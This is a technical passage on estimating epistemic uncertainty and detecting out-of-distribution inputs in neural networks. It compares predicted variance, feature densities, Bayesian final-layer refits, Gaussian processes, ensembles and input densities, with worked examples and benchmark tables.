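In the position paper *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue for a broad definition that includes every source of deviation from the truth. They list five. For a depth network, these would be:

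- no network of its design can represent the right rule;
- training systematically pulls it away from the best rule it could represent;
- other training photographs would have produced another network;
- so would other random starting weights;
- the new photographs come from a different distribution.

By this definition, the usual estimates count some epistemic uncertainty as noise. Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble on a curve whose left side had steep wiggles and almost no noise. The networks all smoothed over the wiggles in the same way, so they predicted too much noise and their predictions differed little. The paper recommends treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty.

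An output-based score can still be useful if it only tends to rise with ignorance. "Quasi-epistemic" would be a fair name for such a score, and "relative" means that the order of its values may carry information while their size doesn't. But we also need evidence that the order is informative. In the coin calculation, the parameters of the best Beta distribution always add up to 2 + 1/λ, whether the network has seen that kind of input twice or 10,000 times. If a trained evidential network gives lower totals to unfamiliar inputs, this comes from how it extrapolates. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* accordingly interprets these networks as energy-based OOD detectors, and concludes that when they work well in practice, they do so despite poor estimates of uncertainty. If a network computes each Dirichlet parameter as the exponential of a logit,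 the logarithm of the parameters' sum is the energy with its sign reversed.

The same caution applies to IO-CUE because it is trained to predict the whole expected squared error, including noise. Its predicted variance may be high at an unusual junction because the frozen model was trained on few junctions, and equally high on a foggy street that is well represented in the training data. Retraining the depth network on more photographs of both places could distinguish the two cases, since only the error at the junction should fall.

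## What is gained by looking at internal features or at several models?

A frozen network computes its outputs from its internal features, so by the data-processing bound the features contain at least as much information about a shift as the outputs do. The practical gain from using them can be large. On the Cells-Tails images, for example, Gustafsson and colleagues improved coverage far more by rejecting images with unusual features than by rejecting those with a high predicted variance. This approach requires no retraining, but it does require access to the network's internals and usually to its training data. Comparing several models requires additional trained models.

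### The density of training features

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, detect unfamiliar images in three steps:

1. Pass every training image through the trained classifier and record its features near the end of the network.
2. For each class, fit a normal distribution to these features, with its own mean and covariance.
3. For a new image, add up the densities of all the classes at its features, weighted by how common each class is. A low total suggests an unfamiliar image.

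They measure ambiguity by the entropy of the class probabilities where the density is high, and disregard the probabilities where the density is low.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested the method on Dirty-MNIST, a mixture of clear and ambiguous handwritten digits, with small pictures of clothes as the unfamiliar data. Entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, but its values for clothes were arbitrary and differed between networks. In a suitable network, feature density separated the clothes from the digits, though not the clear digits from the ambiguous ones. When the training set grew from 1% to 10% of the data, the density of test digits rose while their entropy stayed about the same. This is the expected result if density measures ignorance and entropy measures noise, because more training data should reduce only ignorance. On several standard benchmarks, the method detected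 unfamiliar images about as well as an ensemble.

However, a density doesn't show how large the error is. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) reports that such methods were good at detecting unfamiliar data but poorly calibrated under shift.

### Refitting the final layer

For regression, one can keep the features frozen and treat only the final layer's weights as unknown. Bayesian linear regression then gives the epistemic variance for an input with feature vector z:

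v(z) = zᵀ (ZᵀZ/σ² + αI)⁻¹ z.

The rows of Z are the feature vectors of the training examples, σ² is the noise variance of the labels, I is the identity matrix, and α is one divided by the prior variance of each weight.

Suppose there are two features, A and B, the frozen network's output is A, and σ² and α are both 1. Over the training photographs, the squares of A add up to 399, the squares of B add up to 3, and the products of A and B add up to zero. The formula then becomes A²/400 + B²/4.

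| A | B | Output | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.0025 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

Any score computed only from the outputs is the same for the first two photographs, but their variances differ by a factor of 401. The third photograph shows how the formula accounts for coverage. The training data constrain the weight of A so tightly that A has to reach 20 to give the same variance as B = 2.

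The sizes of individual training errors don't appear in the formula. Procházka (2026) proves in *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* that this holds for a wider class of models. If the network made much larger errors on wet streets than on dry ones, the variance for wet streets would not rise. The formula measures only how well the training data cover an input. It also gives a variance of zero to any input for which both features are zero, however strange the input is.

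### Three tasks with foreign data

Procházka also measured how much these choices affect detection. Models trained on sentence pairs, faces and red wines had to identify news text, small photographs of animals and vehicles, and white wines, respectively, as foreign. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Source of the variance | Passes per input | Text | Images | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance | 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
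| Bayesian final layer, used throughout training | 1 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Bayesian final layer, added after training (Laplace approximation) | 1 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Bayesian final layer, trained by a variational approximation | 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Final-layer variance trained to fit the labels | 1 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Bayesian refit on that model's frozen features | 1 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
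| Monte Carlo dropout | 50 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

The average AUROC over the three tasks was 0.55 for the predicted variance, 0.87 for the refit and 0.85 for the ensemble. On wine, the predicted variance did worse than chance, and reversing its ranking would give only 0.63. The comparison is slightly unfair to the predicted variance, because Procházka set every value below the average for familiar data to zero, which discards the ordering among those values.

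The fifth and sixth rows use the same frozen features, so the difference between them comes entirely from how the variance is calculated. Training the variance to fit the labels gave better predictions on familiar data, but it made the variance reflect the sizes of the errors more and coverage less. Procházka therefore suggests using two variances, one for the expected error and a refitted one for detecting shift.

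Refits also worked on ordinary networks that predict only a mean. Across all the networks and tasks, the refits' AUROCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.96. This part of the study measured only detection, so it doesn't show whether the refitted variance would rank the errors on white wine.

### Feature collapse

Feature-based scores fail when a network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones, a problem called *feature collapse*. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a score based on feature distances could detect dogs as unfamiliar. Classifying the three training classes didn't require features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the score had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

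Mukhoti and colleagues try to prevent collapse by keeping the distance between two inputs' features within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs:

K₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ K₂ · d(x, x′).

Here h gives the features, d is a distance between inputs, and K₁ and K₂ are positive constants. The lower limit rules out collapse, and the upper limit stops trivial changes to the input from moving the features far. To encourage both, the method uses *residual connections*, through which a layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, and *spectral normalisation*, which limits how much each layer's weights can stretch a vector. If the correction changes at most half as fast as its input, two inputs a distance 1 apart are still between 0.5 and 1.5 apart after one layer. But after ten such layers, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Spectral normalisation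 also has to be applied during training, so it can't be added to a model that is already frozen.

*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) uses features from an earlier layer rather than a later one. Long training makes the features of inputs from the same class nearly identical, mostly in the later layers. In a network trained only on cats and dogs, earlier layers may still separate a mouse from a cat.

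To choose a layer, they calculate what share of the features' total variance lies within classes. Suppose cats average −5 and dogs 5 on some feature, and the two are equally common. If the variance within each class is 1, the total is 26 and the share is 4%. If the variance within each class is 9, the total is 34 and the share is 26%. Among layers where the share exceeds 20%, they pick the one where assigning each image to the nearest class average is most accurate. Choosing a layer this way requires no unfamiliar data.

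On Dirty-MNIST, using features from an earlier layer raised the AUROC for detecting clothes from 0.93 to 1.00 in VGG-16, which has no residual connections. In ResNet-18, which has them, the AUROC was 0.99 at either layer. This is an easy test because clothes look very unlike digits, and even the collapsed features separated the two fairly well.

Whether an earlier layer helps on harder tests depends on the shift. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that earlier layers were better at separating textures and corrupted photographs, while the final layer was best for artistic renditions and for NINCO's new classes. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found that using a single intermediate layer gave at best small and inconsistent gains over the final one. Combining layers avoids the need to guess the shift, and it improved detection on every dataset in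 the sparse-autoencoder experiments, though one of the two older scores tested there did not benefit.

Features from a separate pretrained network have a different weakness: they are poor at detecting new classes within a familiar kind of image. On datasets that each contain one kind of image, such as medical scans, Yang and colleagues could catch 95% of images of other kinds while flagging 0.9% of familiar images. To catch 95% of images from new classes of the same kind, they had to flag 79.7% of familiar images. With a classifier fine-tuned on the same datasets, the corresponding figures were 38.9% and 61.8%. Yang and colleagues therefore run the pretrained network first, then apply the classifier's own features to the images it doesn't flag.

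### A frozen robot policy

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, used features to replace an ensemble in robot control. Their frozen network, SmolVLA, moves a simulated robot arm according to camera images and a written instruction. They store the network's features for its training demonstrations and score a new situation z by the variance of a Gaussian process:

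u(z) = 1 − kᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k.

The vector k contains the similarities between z and the stored examples, K contains the similarities among the examples, and λ is a small constant. Similarity is exp(−distance²/2ℓ²), where ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With a single stored example and a negligible λ, the variance is 0 at the example, 0.75 where the similarity is 0.5, and almost 1 far from the example.

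The table compares two versions with the disagreement between two separately trained networks. The first version uses features from the part of the model that processes images and language, and the second uses features from the part that produces the movements.

| | Image and language features | Movement features | Two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between uncertainty and failure across ten tasks | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
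| Success rate after 75 requests for demonstrations | 65.7% | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| AUROC for failures within a task | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| AUROC for altered starting situations | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Minutes to score 500 situations | 0.8 | 8.9 | 38.8 |

The single network was competitive throughout, and scoring with it was up to about 50 times faster. Requesting demonstrations at random led to a success rate of 54.7%, so all three scores were useful for choosing which ones to request.

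The result in the first row is weaker than it looks because the test mostly measured whether a score could tell tasks apart. At the start, the network had demonstrations for only three of the ten tasks, and it almost always failed the other seven. Counting the demonstrations for each task gave a rank correlation of 0.82, higher than any uncertainty score. Within a task, the scores were only slightly better than guessing, partly because chance had a large effect on outcomes. After ten rounds of new demonstrations, 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts from the same starting situation.

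Keller and colleagues therefore altered the situations within each task. Changes that were easier to detect generally reduced success more, but mild image noise, for example, raised some detection scores without reducing success. When the arm's reported position was wrong by 3 centimetres, the version using image and language features had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. The same method applied directly to the reported position reached 1.00, so the later features had lost information that was clearly present in the input.

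They also tested the spread of one network's sampled movements, a score based on its outputs. At first, this spread had a rank correlation of 0.64 with how few demonstrations a task had. After ten rounds, when every task had some demonstrations, the correlation was only 0.21, compared with 0.82 for the disagreement between the two networks. The spread had mainly distinguished tasks with some demonstrations from tasks with none.

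### How much can disagreement express?

An ensemble needs no access to internal features, but it has limits of its own. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, show that disagreement among M equally weighted models can add at most log M to the entropy of their averaged prediction, however strange the input. The added entropy equals the information an answer would give about which model produced it, and identifying one of M models takes at most log M. For example, if five classifiers are each certain of a different class, their individual entropies are zero, and the entropy of their average is log 5, or about 1.61 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms).

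This ceiling applies to entropy, not to the variance of numerical predictions. If the predictions of several depth models move ten times as far apart, their variance becomes a hundred times as large.

Aldomà and colleagues trained five small classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of 80% familiar images and 20% house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but the classifiers didn't systematically disagree more about them than about familiar images. The ceiling alone can't explain this, because detection would have been perfect if the house numbers had reached it and the familiar images had not.

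A likelier reason is that each classifier was right only about 68% of the time, so the classifiers probably disagreed about many familiar images too. Lahlou and colleagues' ensemble had an AUROC of 0.93 on the same two datasets, which suggests the result depends heavily on the models' quality. Better models can still make the same error, and measuring how much they disagree doesn't reveal it.

### Modelling the inputs as well

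Because predictions describe labels, Aldomà and colleagues argue that uncertainty estimates should also include how plausible the input itself is. They propose modelling

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x),

where p(x) is the probability density of the input and p(y | x) is the usual prediction. In their mixed test, multiplying the predicted probability by the true input density was much better for deciding which answers to trust than using disagreement or the maximum probability. A deployed system wouldn't know the true density, and they acknowledge that estimating it for images is very hard.

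Li and colleagues object that even a perfect density answers a different question. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is out-of-distribution are proportional to

p(x | OOD) / p(x),

and p(x) supplies only the denominator. In their example, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with variance 1. Scoring inputs by the true familiar density gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, with its mean moved far to the left, gives 0.92, the best possible value, because it treats larger inputs as more suspicious.

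But the wrong model has a higher AUROC than the true density only because the shift happens to be to the right. If the unfamiliar mean were −2, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.08, while the true density's would still be 0.86.

A harder problem is that density depends on the scale of measurement. If the brightness of a set of images is spread evenly between 1 and 100, the density is the same at every value. If the brightness of the same images is measured on a logarithmic scale, the density at 100 is a hundred times the density at 1. The ratio in Li and colleagues' formula doesn't change with the scale, because rescaling multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same factor.

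Their objection also applies to feature densities. They fitted one normal distribution per class to a ResNet-50's features, much as Mukhoti and colleagues do, then made the fit worse by replacing the measured covariances step by step with a standard one. Detection improved at every step. A feature density can therefore be a useful score, but fitting the familiar data more closely doesn't necessarily improve it.

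The table sets out what each approach requires and where it fails.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | What it can detect | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance | Outputs | None beyond the prediction | Difficulties present in the training data | New difficulties that resemble easy inputs |
| Feature density | Features and labelled training data | One pass over the training data | Inputs with rare features | Feature collapse |
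| Bayesian refit | Features and labelled training data | One pass and a matrix inversion | Directions in feature space with little training data | Feature collapse, or features close to zero |
| Gaussian process on features | Features and training inputs | One pass, plus a matrix that grows with the number of stored examples | Inputs far from every stored example | Feature collapse, or harmless novelty |
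| Separate pretrained network | Inputs and training inputs | Running a second network | Other kinds of image | New classes within the same kind of image |
| Monte Carlo dropout | The network's internals | Many passes per input | Inputs whose predictions change when parts are off | Errors that persist in every pass |
| Ensemble | Training data and the means to train | Several training runs, and one pass per model | Inputs on which the models disagree | Errors that all the models share |
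| Input density | Inputs and training inputs | Training a model of the inputs | Improbable inputs | Unfamiliar inputs in dense regions |
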